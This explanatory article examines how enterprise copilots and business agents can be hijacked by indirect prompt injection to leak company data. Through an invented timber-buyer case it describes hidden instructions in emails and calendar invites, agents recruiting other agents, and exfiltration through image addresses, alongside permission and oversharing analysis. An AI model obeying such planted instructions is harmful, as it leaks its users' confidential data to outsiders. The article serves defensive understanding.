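# Enterprise copilots and business agents as targets for data theft

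## What are enterprise copilots and business agents, and how can text hijack them?

An enterprise copilot is an AI assistant that answers an employee's questions from the organisation's own mail, files, chats and records. A business agent is an AI system inside business software that reads records and takes actions, with or without a user present. Both rely on a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. Companies buy them because the model's input can include company data, such as last week's emails, the current contract or a customer's complaint.

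Much of that data comes from outside the company, in suppliers' emails, customers' support tickets and web forms filled in by strangers. If an outsider puts instructions in such text, an assistant that later reads it may follow them as if its user had given them, and may send the outsider any data it can access. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. The attacker doesn't need to steal a password or get a malicious program onto anyone's computer.

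### The products and their users

Microsoft 365 Copilot works inside Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office software. According to Microsoft's *What information does Copilot use to answer my prompt*, it draws on the emails, files, chats, meetings and business accounts that the user already works with, on the public web, and on anything the user attaches to a question. It originally only answered questions and drafted text. On an earnings call in July 2026, Microsoft (2026) described two additions: Cowork, which carries out multi-step tasks, and Autopilots, which run for long periods on their own. By October the company had combined chat, Cowork, Autopilot and a coding tool in a single update, according to Mint's *Microsoft posts blockbuster quarterly results riding on AI boom*, so the same product can be both a copilot and a business agent.

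Many companies keep their customer records in Salesforce's software, and Agentforce is Salesforce's family of agents for that software. A glossary that the brokerage Webull published with a Salesforce earnings call describes Agentforce as autonomous agents and tools that automate workflows and customer interactions. Such an agent can look up an order, answer the customer in a chat window and update the record, with no employee in the conversation. Some of its users are therefore people the company has never met.

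ServiceNow's software helps large companies run daily operations "from IT support to customer service" (Asianet Newsable, *NOW Stock Declines Double Digits After Hours On Earnings Miss*, 2026). Much of that work comes in as tickets, such as a request for a laptop or a question about parental leave. The company's Now Assist agents read the tickets and can sort, answer and update them. Google's Gemini Enterprise is closer to Microsoft's product. Employees use it to ask questions about company data in Google's own office programs and, through connectors (links that let an assistant search or act on another application's data), in other vendors' software. They can also build agents on top of it.

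Microsoft publishes the closest thing to a count of copilot users. Copilot had 15 million paying users in January 2026 and more than 20 million by April, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says AI success is "more about getting intense users..."* (2026). In July Microsoft reported more than 30 million paid seats, each a licence for one person. NHS England was rolling Copilot out to 505,000 clinicians and staff, and HSBC had committed to 200,000 seats. Redmond (2026), in *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results*, put all paid Microsoft 365 seats at 470 million in October. Roughly one in fifteen of those seats had Copilot if the July figure still held, but it had probably grown. Microsoft gave no new user total in October, as Millward (2026) noted in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*, but it claimed that daily users had risen by nearly 50% in a quarter and more than fivefold in a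 year.

Agents are harder to count than seats. Agent 365, Microsoft's system for registering and managing agents, held nearly 40 million in July and, as Mint reported, over 50 million in October, though such a register can include agents that hardly anyone uses. Salesforce (2026) instead counts the tasks its agents do, using its own measure, "Agentic Work Units". In December 2026 it announced 15.2 billion to date, including 7.2 billion in the latest quarter. That was up from 3.2 billion the quarter before, but part of the increase came from counting two more products, Fin and Qualified. Agentforce's revenue is hard to compare over time for the same reason. Salesforce put it at an annual rate of over $1.5 billion in August, but that quarter it also widened the category to include Slackbot, the assistant in its Slack chat program, and other AI products.

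ServiceNow (2026) reported in October that customers' use of its agents in live operation had grown more than thirteenfold in a year, though that rate doesn't show how much customers used them at the start. It also raised its target for the yearly value of AI contracts from $1 billion to $1.7 billion. According to Asianet Newsable, its chief executive conceded that the real acceleration from AI products would come as deployments mature in 2027. These figures all come from companies addressing their investors. They are good evidence that some very large organisations now use the systems beyond trials, but not of how much sensitive data the systems handle on a given day.

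### One request, from question to tool call

In an invented example, Dana buys timber for a furniture maker. A sawmill that supplies her has emailed about next year's contract, and she asks her AI assistant what the sawmill wants changed and how she should reply.

Before passing this question to the model, the assistant carries out retrieval, which means it searches data stores and places the passages it finds in the model's input. In Microsoft's product, the search goes through Microsoft Graph, the interface programs use to reach a customer's mail, files and calendars. According to Microsoft's architecture guide for Copilot, this search takes place inside the user's tenant, the customer's own partition of Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft calls the whole step grounding. For Dana, the search finds the sawmill's email, the current contract, and an internal memo that records the highest price her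 firm is willing to pay. She has the right to open all three, which matters because Copilot, as Microsoft explains in *Explore how Microsoft 365 Copilot works*, reaches only data that the user can already reach.

A component called the orchestrator then assembles the model's input. It combines Dana's question with the retrieved passages and a system prompt, a set of rules from the vendor that she never sees. Connell's *How Microsoft 365 Copilot Works* describes the system prompt as setting out what the model may and may not do. The model receives one long text containing the vendor's rules, Dana's question, her firm's contract, her firm's secret price ceiling, and several paragraphs written by someone at a sawmill.

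After the model produces an answer, the software around it does more work before Dana sees anything. Microsoft lists further calls to Graph, responsible AI checks, security, compliance and privacy reviews, and "command generation". A single question can therefore cause several rounds of retrieval, and the output can include commands as well as prose.

An assistant acts through those commands. The language model can only produce text, so to send an email it names the mail tool and fills in the recipient, subject and body in an agreed format. Ordinary software recognises the format and runs the tool. The result goes back into the model's input, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer instead of another tool call. Dana's assistant might draft the reply and wait for her to approve it, while a business agent with the same tool might send it without approval. Microsoft already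 offers agents more than 650,000 actions in Dynamics 365, its software for sales, finance and personnel records.

Every tool call is a piece of generated text, and it depends on everything in the input, including the paragraphs from the sawmill.

### Why the model cannot reliably tell data from instructions

Older software has a good defense against hostile text. For a web shop that looks up customers by name, the programmer writes the database command in advance and leaves a marked gap for the name. The database interprets the command before it receives the name, so if a customer types a command into the name field, the database searches for that text as a name instead of running it.

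Language models have no such gap. A model receives its input as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words in numerical form, and computes each next token from the whole sequence. The programmer Simon Willison, quoted in ArnoldIT's *The Three LLM Factors that Invite Cyberattacks* (2025), writes that models cannot reliably weigh instructions by where they came from, because everything ends up "glued together into a sequence of tokens". His warning covers web pages, emails, documents and even images.

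Developers try to restore the distinction by putting special markers around the system prompt, the user's words and the retrieved passages, and by training models to give the vendor's rules and the user's request more weight than a sentence in an attachment. This makes a model less likely to follow planted instructions. But the markers are tokens in the same sequence, and the extra weight is a tendency learned in training, unlike the database's rule, which applies every time, so an attacker who fails with one wording can try another.

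Better training also faces a difficulty in principle, because the assistant's job sometimes includes following instructions in a document. If Dana had written "Send the sawmill the delivery forms they ask for," the assistant would need to act on the sentence in the email that asks for the forms. If she had asked only for a summary, it would need to report that sentence instead. The wording is the same in both cases, so the right response depends on what Dana wanted and how far she would trust the sender. The model has to infer both from the text it is given.

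### Direct, indirect and second-order injection

In a direct prompt injection, the user types the hostile instructions. For example, a visitor to a company's website might try to persuade the support agent to ignore its rules. An employee gains little by doing this to a copilot that can open only her own files, since she could open them herself. An attacker can gain much more from an agent that answers the public and has wider permissions than the public does.

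Indirect prompt injection hides instructions in content that the system reads, so that it follows them as if its user had given them. In Dana's case, the email might carry an extra sentence below the signature, in white letters on a white background. The sentence instructs any assistant that processes the message to mention the buyer's price ceiling in the reply. Dana would not see it on her screen, but the assistant would read it because it processes the message's text regardless of color. The attacker does not have to know when Dana will ask her question, because retrieval will find an email about next year's timber contract whenever she asks about that contract.

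The email can do harm without reaching Dana's own assistant. Suppose it goes to the firm's general enquiries address, where a simple agent sorts the post. This agent cannot open contracts or memos, but it can hand tasks to a finance agent that can. The planted text makes the sorting agent ask the finance agent for the price ceiling. The finance agent has never read the sawmill's email and receives only what looks like a routine request from inside the firm. This is a second-order prompt injection, in which planted text makes one agent recruit another, usually more privileged, agent to do the harm.

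A zero-click attack needs no click or approval by the victim, though the victim may have to use the assistant normally. Dana opens no attachment, follows no link and may not have opened the email, but nothing happens until she asks about the contract. EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that made the term familiar in this field, was zero-click in this sense. If an agent starts work whenever a message arrives, the victim doesn't have to use it at all for the attack to begin.

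### The confused deputy

The underlying fault is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 paper, tells what its author, Hardy, called a "nearly true story" from about a decade earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a protected system directory, so the operators had given it permission to write to any file there, including the company's billing records. According to Agent Communications Vault's *The Confused Deputy (or why capabilities might have been invented)*, a customer one day named the billing file as the place for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

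The customer had no right to touch that file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked only the compiler's rights. All the access controls worked as designed. The compiler had authority from both the customer who ran it and the operators who installed it, but it had no way to specify which authority it was using when it opened a file. Such a program is called a confused deputy because it uses one party's authority on another's behalf without detecting that it is doing so.

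Dana's assistant is in the same position. The sawmill is not allowed to read the memo, but Dana is, and the assistant reads it with her permission while following the sawmill's sentence. The assurance that Copilot opens only what its user can open is sound, but it does not stop the attack, because the permission check tests whether Dana is allowed to see the memo, and she is. Microsoft's promise that agents in Dynamics 365 work under the same permissions as any application user has the same gap.

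The analogy also understates the problem in one respect, because a language model can take direction from any sentence it reads. Hardy's compiler accepted outside input only in the name of an output file, so a programmer who understood the fault could add a check there. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) predicts that AI agents will multiply confusable deputies "at superhuman rates". It recommends capabilities, the remedy Hardy drew from his story, under which a program must present a specific right to each thing it accesses instead of relying on its general authority. Semgrep sells security tools to programmers, so it has a commercial interest in raising alarm, but its description of the fault matches Hardy's.

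### The lethal trifecta

An attacker can use a confused deputy to steal data only under certain conditions. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (16 June 2025), Willison lists three: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could send the data out. Sending data to a place an attacker controls is called exfiltration.

Dana's case has all of them. The memo with the price ceiling is private data. The sawmill's email is untrusted content, even if the sawmill is honest, because someone else may have got into its mail account. The tool that sends replies is the way out. Without the memo, the assistant would have no price ceiling to reveal. If the assistant never read mail from outside, the hidden sentence would never enter the model's input. If it could not send anything, the worst result would be that Dana sees her own firm's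 price ceiling in an answer for no apparent reason.

The last of these is harder to arrange than it sounds, because a mail tool is only one possible exit route for data. An assistant's answer can include an image whose web address contains the stolen words. When the user's program fetches the image to display it, it sends those words to whoever runs the website. A link can work in a similar way if the user clicks it, and so can a request to an outside search service. A company that reviews its assistant's abilities by reading a list of tools could miss these routes, because none of them looks like a tool for sending messages.

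Willison, in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, his index of later writing on the subject, states without exceptions that if you grant a system all three, "you have a nasty security hole". The way models read their input makes such theft possible, but an attempt can still fail, since the planted sentence has to get past the model's training and any filters the vendor has added. The rule covers only theft. If Dana's assistant could edit the firm's payment records, a planted instruction could change the sawmill's bank details to the attacker's without any private data leaving the firm.

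The rule is uncomfortable for companies because most of them buy an assistant that can, from the first day, read internal files, read mail from suppliers and send replies. An assistant that lacked any one of these abilities would be safer, but few companies would pay for it. The size of the possible loss depends on whose permissions the assistant uses and on how many files the company has left open to people who do not need them.

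## Whose permissions does a business agent use?

Some business agents use delegated access, so they can reach what the user they act for can reach. An agent can instead have its own identity, an account or stored credential that it uses no matter who is talking to it. It can also run on its builder's credentials, so that everyone who uses the agent works with the builder's permissions.

Suppose Dana, the timber buyer, asks an agent for the sawmill's bank details, which are in a file only the finance team may open. Under delegated access, the search finds nothing because Dana may not open the file. If the agent has its own account, the result depends on what an administrator allowed that account to read. If a finance manager built the agent and it runs on her credentials, Dana gets the bank details, and an outsider who hijacks the agent with planted text might get them too.

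### What the vendors' agents use

Microsoft 365 Copilot uses delegated access, so it never searches beyond the signed-in user's permissions. According to Microsoft, it also follows the company's sign-in rules, such as requiring a second proof of identity or an approved device. Those rules can stop a thief who has an employee's password, but they don't stop an attacker's instruction in an email, because the employee has already signed in by the time the assistant reads it.

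Copilot Studio, Microsoft's program for building agents, leaves more to the customer. The person who builds an agent, whom Microsoft calls a maker, often adds a tool that requires a sign-in, such as a database connector. The agent can ask each user to sign in to the database, which limits it to what that user can do there, or it can use the maker's credentials for everyone. Microsoft warns that the second option might let users retrieve information or perform actions that only the maker's account permits. Both options are available by default, so unless an administrator intervenes, the choice falls to the maker, who may know very little about access control.

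Makers have a legitimate reason to lend an agent their credentials. Staff may need to look up or submit records in a database where they have no accounts, and sharing one person's access is quicker than arranging it for all of them. But this gives the agent more access than the task needs. Maester's *AI agents should avoid using author (maker) authentication for tools*, part of a set of automated security tests for Microsoft's cloud, flags such agents because they work with the maker's full permissions regardless of who is chatting and bypass separation of duties, the practice of dividing a sensitive job so that no one person can do all of it.

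When an agent runs on its maker's credentials, the number of people who can use that access depends on how widely the maker shares the agent. In October 2025 Microsoft began to give administrators control over who may share agents from Copilot Studio's Agent Builder with a whole organisation, but sharing worked as before unless they used it. Administrators would also have to turn on the option to block maker credentials, which was due for general release on 25 August 2026, according to a Microsoft notice reproduced by itelio.

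If an administrator blocks the use of the maker's credentials, every tool call needs a live user's sign-in, and agents that start on a schedule or in response to an event fail because they have no credentials. A company that wants an agent to sort its incoming mail overnight therefore has a reason to leave the option on. That agent reads strangers' messages with nobody watching, and if it follows an instruction planted in one of them, it acts with the maker's permissions.

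Microsoft also lets administrators require everyone who talks to an agent to sign in through Entra ID, its directory of company accounts. It claims that this significantly reduces the risk of exfiltration. The requirement keeps anonymous users from talking to the agent, but it does not stop an outsider from writing something that the agent will read later.

Agentforce and ServiceNow agents serve such different users that a company can't tell from the product's name whose permissions an agent uses. A customer who asks a furniture maker's Agentforce agent about a late sofa usually has no account in the firm's Salesforce records, so the agent can't use the customer's permissions. The company has to supply an identity or credential that can read every customer's orders, because any customer might ask. A ServiceNow agent that tells an employee how much leave she has left could use her permissions,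 but one that sorts new tickets before anyone has opened them needs permissions from another source. To find out what these agents can read, a company has to check the account each one uses.

Those accounts can have very broad access. The *State of Data Security Report* (2025) from Varonis, which sells data security software, found that one in ten accounts could export all of a company's Salesforce data, and that every company had at least one such account. The count includes both people's accounts and the service accounts that programs use, and the report doesn't show how many had an agent attached. It does show that an administrator could easily give an agent access to all of a company's Salesforce data by assigning it an existing account.

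### How Copilot filters a search

Delegated access only works if the search respects each user's rights. Copilot searches an index, a catalogue prepared in advance so that it doesn't have to read every file for each search. Microsoft builds one index for the whole organisation from the text files in SharePoint, its system for shared files and sites, and uses a separate user-level index for material such as a person's mailbox. The index represents each piece of text as a vector, a list of numbers, with similar meanings placed close together. Copilot can therefore match a question to a passage that shares none of its words. In Microsoft's example, a user looks for an email in which a colleague praised a vendor's design work, and the search also covers related words such as "elated" and "amazed".

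This index may contain both the memo with Dana's price ceiling and the minutes of last month's board meeting. When a user searches, the software shows a result only if that user already has access to the file behind it. Permission to view the file is enough, even if the user has never opened it and has no reason to. Microsoft stated the requirement as "at least view permissions" in 2024, and Collab365's *Microsoft details what Copilot can access and retain* reports that an August update kept the rule.

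Customers can't turn the index off, though they can exclude particular sites from it. Microsoft says Copilot also generally can't read an unopened document if its author has encrypted it under a label and chosen who may use it. Dana's assistant therefore can't read some files that she could open herself.

The material an assistant can search can also grow without anyone changing a permission. Microsoft (2026) announced in April that from late May Copilot would draw on posts in private communities and on event content. Copilot would still respect existing permissions, but customers could not turn the change off. An employee who had joined a private community years ago would have the same permissions as before, but her assistant could now search the community's posts, and so could anyone able to hijack the assistant.

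### Two thousand files or two hundred thousand

Suppose Dana needs 2,000 files for her work, such as contracts, orders and delivery notes, but her account can open 200,000. The other 198,000 include files from old projects, another department's budgets and a spreadsheet of salaries that someone in personnel saved in the wrong place. She doesn't know most of these files exist.

Dana would need 3,300 hours to find the surplus by hand at one minute a file, or more than a year and a half of full-time work, and she has no reason to start. Her firm could leave the salary spreadsheet open to everyone for years without anyone noticing any harm. Dana always had permission to read it, but in practice the effort of finding it kept it private.

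Copilot removes that effort. Microsoft's *Assess and Remediate Data Oversharing for Copilot Readiness* describes nearly the same case, a site of sensitive personnel documents open to all staff. The site may have gone unnoticed while people had to navigate to it, but Copilot brings up its contents when someone asks a matching question. Employees could already search the same SharePoint sites, so this slightly overstates the change. But that search mostly needed the right keyword, and it returned a list of files that someone still had to open and read. An assistant can find the passage by its meaning and put the figure in its answer.

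For an honest employee, this might cause an awkward moment, as when Dana asks what a buyer's pay review usually involves and learns what her manager earns. Her questions are mostly about timber, so they rarely reach the surplus files. Those files matter more to an attacker, because an instruction hidden in the sawmill's email could tell the assistant to search everything Dana's account can reach for things she would never ask about, such as salaries, passwords or plans to sell the company. The attacker could search 200,000 files instead of 2,000, although a single attack would take only some of them.

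Security staff call this oversharing, meaning that files or records are open to more people than need them. Oversharing lets an attacker steal more data through a successful injection, but it doesn't make the injection more likely to succeed.

### How files stay open to everyone

Minasyan (2025), who works on Microsoft's tools for dealing with oversharing, writes in *Mitigate Oversharing to Govern Microsoft 365 Copilot and Agents* that most oversharing inside companies comes from settings, not bad intentions. One common cause is the privacy setting of a SharePoint site, which its creator usually sets to public or private at the start. Microsoft explains that "public" lets anyone in the organisation, and so Copilot, find what is on the site. Someone who sets up a site for the summer party may reasonably choose public, but two years later the same site may hold the party's invoices, with the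 suppliers' bank details on them.

Microsoft's software has a built-in group called "everyone except external users". Adding it to a site takes one step and gives the whole workforce access, including people who join years later. On an event page posted by Gilbert (2025), a Microsoft employee confirmed that Copilot returns content from such sites to anyone in the organisation, unless an administrator has blocked the site from Copilot's searches.

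Inherited permissions cause problems in two ways. A file normally takes its permissions from the site that holds it, so a payroll spreadsheet saved on an open site is open too, even though nobody decided to share it. If someone gives a folder its own permissions, it no longer inherits the site's. An administrator who later closes the site to other departments may unknowingly leave that folder open. Minasyan lists this kind of mismatch as broken inheritance.

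Links that work for the whole organisation are less dangerous than people often assume because, according to Microsoft, a person can find the file through search or Copilot only after clicking the link. However, Microsoft's software counts the link as clicked for up to 100 individual recipients when someone sends it by Outlook email, in a Teams chat or from the SharePoint or OneDrive website. If Dana's manager emails a link to eighty named colleagues, all eighty of their assistants can find the file immediately, even if nobody reads the message. If he posts it in a Teams channel with 3,000 members, only the assistants of those who click the link can find the file.

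Accounts can also keep their permissions after their owners leave. Varonis found accounts of former employees or contractors that still worked in 88% of the organisations it examined, with an average of 15,000 per organisation. A thief who gets the password to such an account inherits its permissions, and may also get an assistant that can search everything the account can read, though the account doesn't expand what Dana's assistant can read. The danger is greater where a former employee built an agent on his own credentials, because the agent could keep using his permissions until someone disabled the account.

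### How much is open

Varonis and Concentric AI, another data security company, have published the most specific counts. Both sell software that finds overshared files and restricts access to them, so they profit when companies worry about the problem. Their counts are still worth considering because they come from the real systems of customers and prospective customers, but the profit motive makes the choice of sample and the definitions important.

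The Varonis report covers nearly 10 billion files, reports and other items at 1,000 organisations across many industries and countries. Nine in ten organisations had sensitive files open to all employees through Microsoft 365 Copilot, and the average organisation gave all employees access to more than 25,000 sensitive folders. Only one in ten had labelled its files, and much of the encryption that limits Copilot depends on labels.

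Varonis said the figures came from its data risk assessments, which it offers free to organisations that might buy its software. An organisation that accepts the offer probably already suspects a problem, so the 1,000 are unlikely to be typical. The nine-in-ten figure counts organisations, so a company with one misplaced file could count the same as one with a million. The folder count gives a better idea of scale, but it is an average, and a few very large organisations could account for much of it.

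Concentric AI's *Data Risk Report 2H 2025* (2025) measures what Copilot did, using records from the firm's own monitoring software at a set of its customers between January and June 2025. On average, Copilot accessed almost three million sensitive records per customer in a little over 3,000 interactions with users. That is about 1,000 sensitive records per interaction, so it seems unlikely that the model read each one. The report doesn't define "accessed", which might mean that the search considered the records or that Copilot could have opened them. We therefore can't treat the three million as a count of records shown to users.

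The calculation may also push the average up. Concentric AI removed outliers, which could move the average either way, but it also dropped every value below 1,000, assuming the customer had already fixed that problem. This excludes the customers with the least exposure. The report is also inconsistent. The share of unrestricted records that contain sensitive data is close to 50% in the text but 40% in the chart, and stale data means older than ten years on one page and older than seven on another.

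Even so, Concentric AI counted far fewer interactions than Varonis assumes when it illustrates the danger. Varonis imagines an insurer with 2,000 employees who each enter 20 prompts a day, which would give 200,000 chances of exposure every week. Concentric AI's average customer had about 115 interactions a week in early 2025. Either very few of those customers' employees were using Copilot, or the software counted only some of what they did. The number of paying Copilot users has multiplied since then, so Concentric AI's figure is probably out of date.

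Concentric AI also found that 57% of the records its customers shared across the whole organisation contained sensitive information, ranging from 44% in technology to 71% in financial services. This seems a more direct measure of oversharing, but the report describes organisation-wide links as open to everyone. Under Microsoft's rules, a colleague who never received or clicked the link can't find the file through Copilot, so most employees' assistants couldn't reach some of those records. Varonis doesn't explain how its own count of exposed files treats unclicked links.

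Microsoft calls oversharing one of the most common risks in deploying Copilot, but gives no figure. The statement carries some weight because it doesn't help sell Copilot, though Microsoft also sells tools for cleaning up permissions and so has a reason to stress the problem. A firmer estimate would need a sample of companies chosen regardless of their interest in buying a remedy, a published definition of "sensitive", and a test of what an ordinary employee's assistant could return. The two reports meet none of these conditions. They make it very likely that oversharing is widespread, at least among organisations that let a security firm examine their systems, but they can't show how much data a typical employee can access without needing it.

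### What a separate identity changes

Companies have long given programs their own accounts, and vendors now offer identities for AI agents. Microsoft's is Entra Agent ID, which Tech Jack Solutions' *How to Secure Microsoft Copilot Studio Agents* (2026) lists as the identity layer for agents built in Copilot Studio. The guide warns that an agent without proper controls has "the same access as a trusted employee with none of the judgment."

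Giving an agent its own account avoids several problems with borrowed credentials. An administrator can let the agent that sorts post at Dana's firm read only the enquiries mailbox, whereas a manager's credentials would also let it into everything else the manager can open. The administrator can suspend the agent without locking the manager out of her work, and the firm can close the manager's account when she leaves without stopping the agent. Activity logs can also attribute the agent's actions to the agent rather than to a person who didn't take them.

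Giving an agent its own identity does not help it judge where an instruction came from, so it is still a confused deputy. The identity also restricts the agent's access only if the rights attached to it are narrow, and an administrator in a hurry can give a new agent the same broad access as an old service account.

For agents that serve many people, replacing delegated access with the agent's own rights can make matters worse. Suppose fifty buyers at Dana's firm each handle different suppliers, and each may see only their own contracts. A shared agent that works entirely under its own account needs access to everyone's contracts. The storage system can no longer keep Dana from seeing a colleague's contracts, because every request comes from the same account. The agent's builder has to add a separate check on who is asking, and if the builder leaves that check to the language model, a well-worded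 instruction may bypass it. A planted email that would have exposed one buyer's contracts under delegated access could now expose those of all fifty.

An agent can have its own identity and still act with a user's rights, so a company doesn't have to use one arrangement for every agent. Delegated access suits an assistant that answers employees, if the employees can't open far more than they need. An agent that works unattended or talks to the public needs its own rights, and its builder can limit the possible loss by giving it one narrow job. Limiting the loss is harder when the job requires data from several applications, each with its own access rules.

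## What changes when connectors join separate data stores?

Dana's firm keeps its contracts in SharePoint, its customers' complaints in Zendesk and its catalogue designs in Canva. Each application has its own accounts and access rules. An assistant needs a connector to each outside application to answer a question that draws on all three. The connector can copy the application's content into the assistant's index in advance, or leave it in place and query the application when someone asks a question. The choice affects how reliably the assistant respects each application's access rules, but under both designs text written by outsiders can reach the assistant alongside the firm's confidential data.

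### Copying content into one index

Microsoft calls the copying kind synced connectors. According to Microsoft's *Connectors overview*, there are more than 100 ready-made ones, for applications such as Google Drive, Salesforce, ServiceNow, Workday and Zendesk. An administrator sets one up for the whole company and gives it credentials for the source. The connector then crawls the application, copying its records into the index where Copilot also searches the company's own files. It stores each item with a title, a link and an access control list, which records who may see the item. When Dana asks about a complaint, Copilot checks that stored list instead of querying Zendesk.

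The stored list can be out of date. If Dana loses her access to complaints on Monday morning, Copilot may still show them to her that evening, because Microsoft warns that permission changes can take up to 24 hours to appear. According to its documentation, permissions update during a full crawl of the entire source, not during the quicker incremental crawl that collects recent changes. For most connectors, a full crawl ran once a day by default. According to Microsoft 365 Roadmap's *Support permission sync missed in incremental crawl* (2025), by October 2026 Microsoft had launched a way to update permissions between full crawls. This should shorten the delay. Deleted records can linger too. Microsoft's guide to the Dynamics 365 connector lists deletions among the changes that a full crawl picks up.

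Group memberships can stay out of date for much longer than a day. Many applications grant permissions to teams that exist only inside the application, such as a complaints team in Zendesk, and a company that builds its own connector can recreate such a team as an "external group". Team 400 (2026), a consultancy that sets up Copilot agents, cautions that the group's membership is a snapshot, which changes only when the connector sends an update. Microsoft's own directory groups change as people join and leave. Someone who left the complaints team last year could still find its records through Copilot, and the error is hard to notice because, as Team 400 writes, "Nobody files a ticket saying 'I can see too much'".

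The connector also has to match accounts in one application to people in another. Some failures are safe because users simply see no results, as happens with SharePoint servers that a company runs itself if the older Active Directory accounts aren't in sync with Entra ID, which Microsoft requires. Other failures could expose data. If a connector matches people by email address, a new employee given a former employee's address could inherit that person's access to old records. An administrator can also skip the matching by making a connector's content visible to everyone, which overrides the permissions in the source. Microsoft warns that doing this by accident can overshare sensitive content. For example, a personnel system's records could be open to the whole firm through Copilot even though the system's own settings still restrict access.

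According to Google Cloud, Gemini Enterprise creates a separate data store for each type of record it ingests, which is Google's term for copying. Jira, a program for tracking tasks, gets one for issues, one for comments and one for attachments. A single question can still draw on several of these stores. Google relies on the company's identity provider, the service that confirms who a user is, to decide which documents that user may see, according to Google Cloud's *Configure identity provider*. Glean, which sells a rival assistant for searching a company's applications, also built its product around an index that holds copies of documents and their permissions.

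In a thread on Google's developer forum, *BigQuery table in Gemini Enterprise is fully accessible despite no access permissions*, a customer reported that a test user could read a database table through Gemini Enterprise without having the rights to it. According to a reply, the database had applied its rules to the service account that fetched the data, not to the test user. One forum thread is weak evidence of how often this happens, but the explanation fits the known weakness of agents with their own identity. Google Cloud advises customers to set up alerts for changes to attribute mappings, the rules that translate a user's details from one directory to another.

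Microsoft is also testing connectors that copy data more narrowly. Topedia's *Self-Serve Sync Connectors in Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat (Preview)* describes connectors for Jira and for Confluence, a program for shared documents, that an employee can set up herself. They copy her content into Microsoft's index, where only she can retrieve it. This avoids much of the trouble with groups, but an attacker who hijacks her assistant can also search the copy.

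### Querying each application live

Microsoft announced in May 2026 that its live connectors, which it calls federated connectors, were generally available for sources including Canva, Google Calendar, HubSpot and Notion. The first time a user uses the Canva connector, they sign in with their own Canva account. After that, Copilot queries Canva whenever it needs data from there, and Canva applies its own access rules to each query. Microsoft's *Federated connectors overview* states that Microsoft 365 keeps no copy of the data. If a Canva administrator removes the user's access, a query five minutes later should return nothing.

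These connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. An application's operator runs an MCP server, a program that gives the assistant a list of tools with descriptions. One tool might search a firm's designs. The model chooses a tool and writes a request in the agreed format, the server carries it out, and the result goes into the model's input as text. One server can work with many assistants, so developers don't have to write a new connector for each.

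MCP standardises how requests and results travel, but it doesn't help the model tell data from instructions. If an outsider plants a sentence in a Notion page, MCP delivers it in the same way as the rest of the page. Tool descriptions are also part of the model's input, so someone running a malicious server could plant instructions there.

Microsoft limits its federated connectors to searching and fetching, so a hijacked Copilot can't use them to change records, although MCP also allows tools that write data. The connectors are on by default. Only administrators can see a new connector for the first seven days, after which it becomes available to users unless an administrator has disabled it. Each user still has to sign in before Copilot can reach her data. Signing in produces a token, a stored credential that saves her from signing in each time, and anyone who stole it might be able to query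 the application without the assistant.

Live querying avoids outdated permission lists, but a company's approval of a connector can become outdated because the provider may add capabilities after the security team reviews it. In *Думаете, что знаете, какие права выдали своему ИИ-агенту?*, published on a Russian security site, Antipov (2026) reported that permissions had changed within six weeks for a third of connectors for Claude and ChatGPT. A company that had checked those connectors in May could have had different permissions in force by July.

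Some applications can be connected either by copying their data into an index or by searching them live. Google Cloud's *Connect Microsoft SharePoint Online* describes one connector that copies a company's SharePoint files and another that passes each question to SharePoint's own search. *Gemini Enterprise*, a configuration guide on Google's forum, compares the two methods. An index is fast and can rank results from different applications together, but it misses changes made since its last update. Live queries are always current, but they are slower and their results stay in separate groups.

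Those separate groups can still be combined in the model's input. Microsoft says a single Copilot conversation can draw on several connectors, and its customers can use synced and federated ones together. An instruction in an indexed ticket could therefore lead Copilot to run a live query in another application. That application would check Dana's access rights correctly and answer, because Copilot sends the request with Dana's sign-in.

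### A calendar, a finance folder and a chat channel

Suppose the furniture maker connects three data stores to Dana's assistant. The first is the calendar, which accepts invitations from anyone who knows an employee's email address. The second is a finance folder that only eleven people can open, including Dana, who needs the budget to plan her timber purchases. The third is an internal chat channel for purchasing and production.

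An attacker sends Dana an invitation to a webinar about timber prices, with an instruction hidden in the description. On Monday she asks her assistant what she has on this week. Retrieval finds the invitation, the model reads the instruction, and the assistant finds the budget in the finance folder and puts figures from it into the address of an image. The folder's access rules don't stop this, because Dana is one of the eleven people allowed to open it.

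If the assistant could read only the calendar, the attacker would have got only a list of meetings. Once the firm connects the finance folder, the folder is only as safe from planted text as the calendar is. The firm can cut the number of people with access to the folder from eleven to five, but this doesn't protect the budget as long as Dana is one of the five and strangers can write in her calendar. Keeping unknown senders' invitations out of the assistant's searches would help more.

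Joining the stores can also reveal something that no single store contains. Suppose the firm plans to close its workshop in Hull, and the directors have kept the plan out of every file that Dana can open. The managing director's shared calendar shows two days in Hull with an employment lawyer. The budget includes rent for the workshop only until June. In the chat channel, a production manager complains that he can't get approval for new saws there. Each fact seems harmless and is stored where it belongs. Dana could have found them all by searching three applications, and then noticed the connection herself, but an assistant that collects everything about Hull shows them to her together.

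Security specialists call this aggregation. Access rules don't prevent it because they apply to one item at a time, and Dana may see every item. A filter that looks for confidential documents finds nothing because no single document is confidential. The attacker can have the model send him the three facts and work out the secret himself, though he would have to know to ask about Hull or take a lot of material and sift it. The published attacks on ChatGPT and Gemini described below all stole information that was already written down in one place, so they demonstrate the danger of planted text in a weak store but not of aggregation.

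### From wrong answers to stolen data

*ConfusedPilot* (2024), an early academic study of planted documents, used Microsoft 365 Copilot as its test case and Hardy's confused deputy as its model. The attacker is an untrustworthy employee who plants text that Copilot will retrieve, which corrupts the answer when a colleague asks a question. The colleague believes the answer because the company treats Copilot as reliable. Copilot links to the documents it used, so a careful reader could trace a strange answer to its source, but only if she noticed that the answer was strange.

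That attacker already works for the company and wants to mislead his colleagues. From 2025, security firms showed that text planted by an outsider could also make an assistant hand over data. The firms that published the best-known demonstrations all sell protection for AI systems, so they gain from alarming results. But they published enough detail for readers to follow each step, and in each case the vendor changed its product in response.

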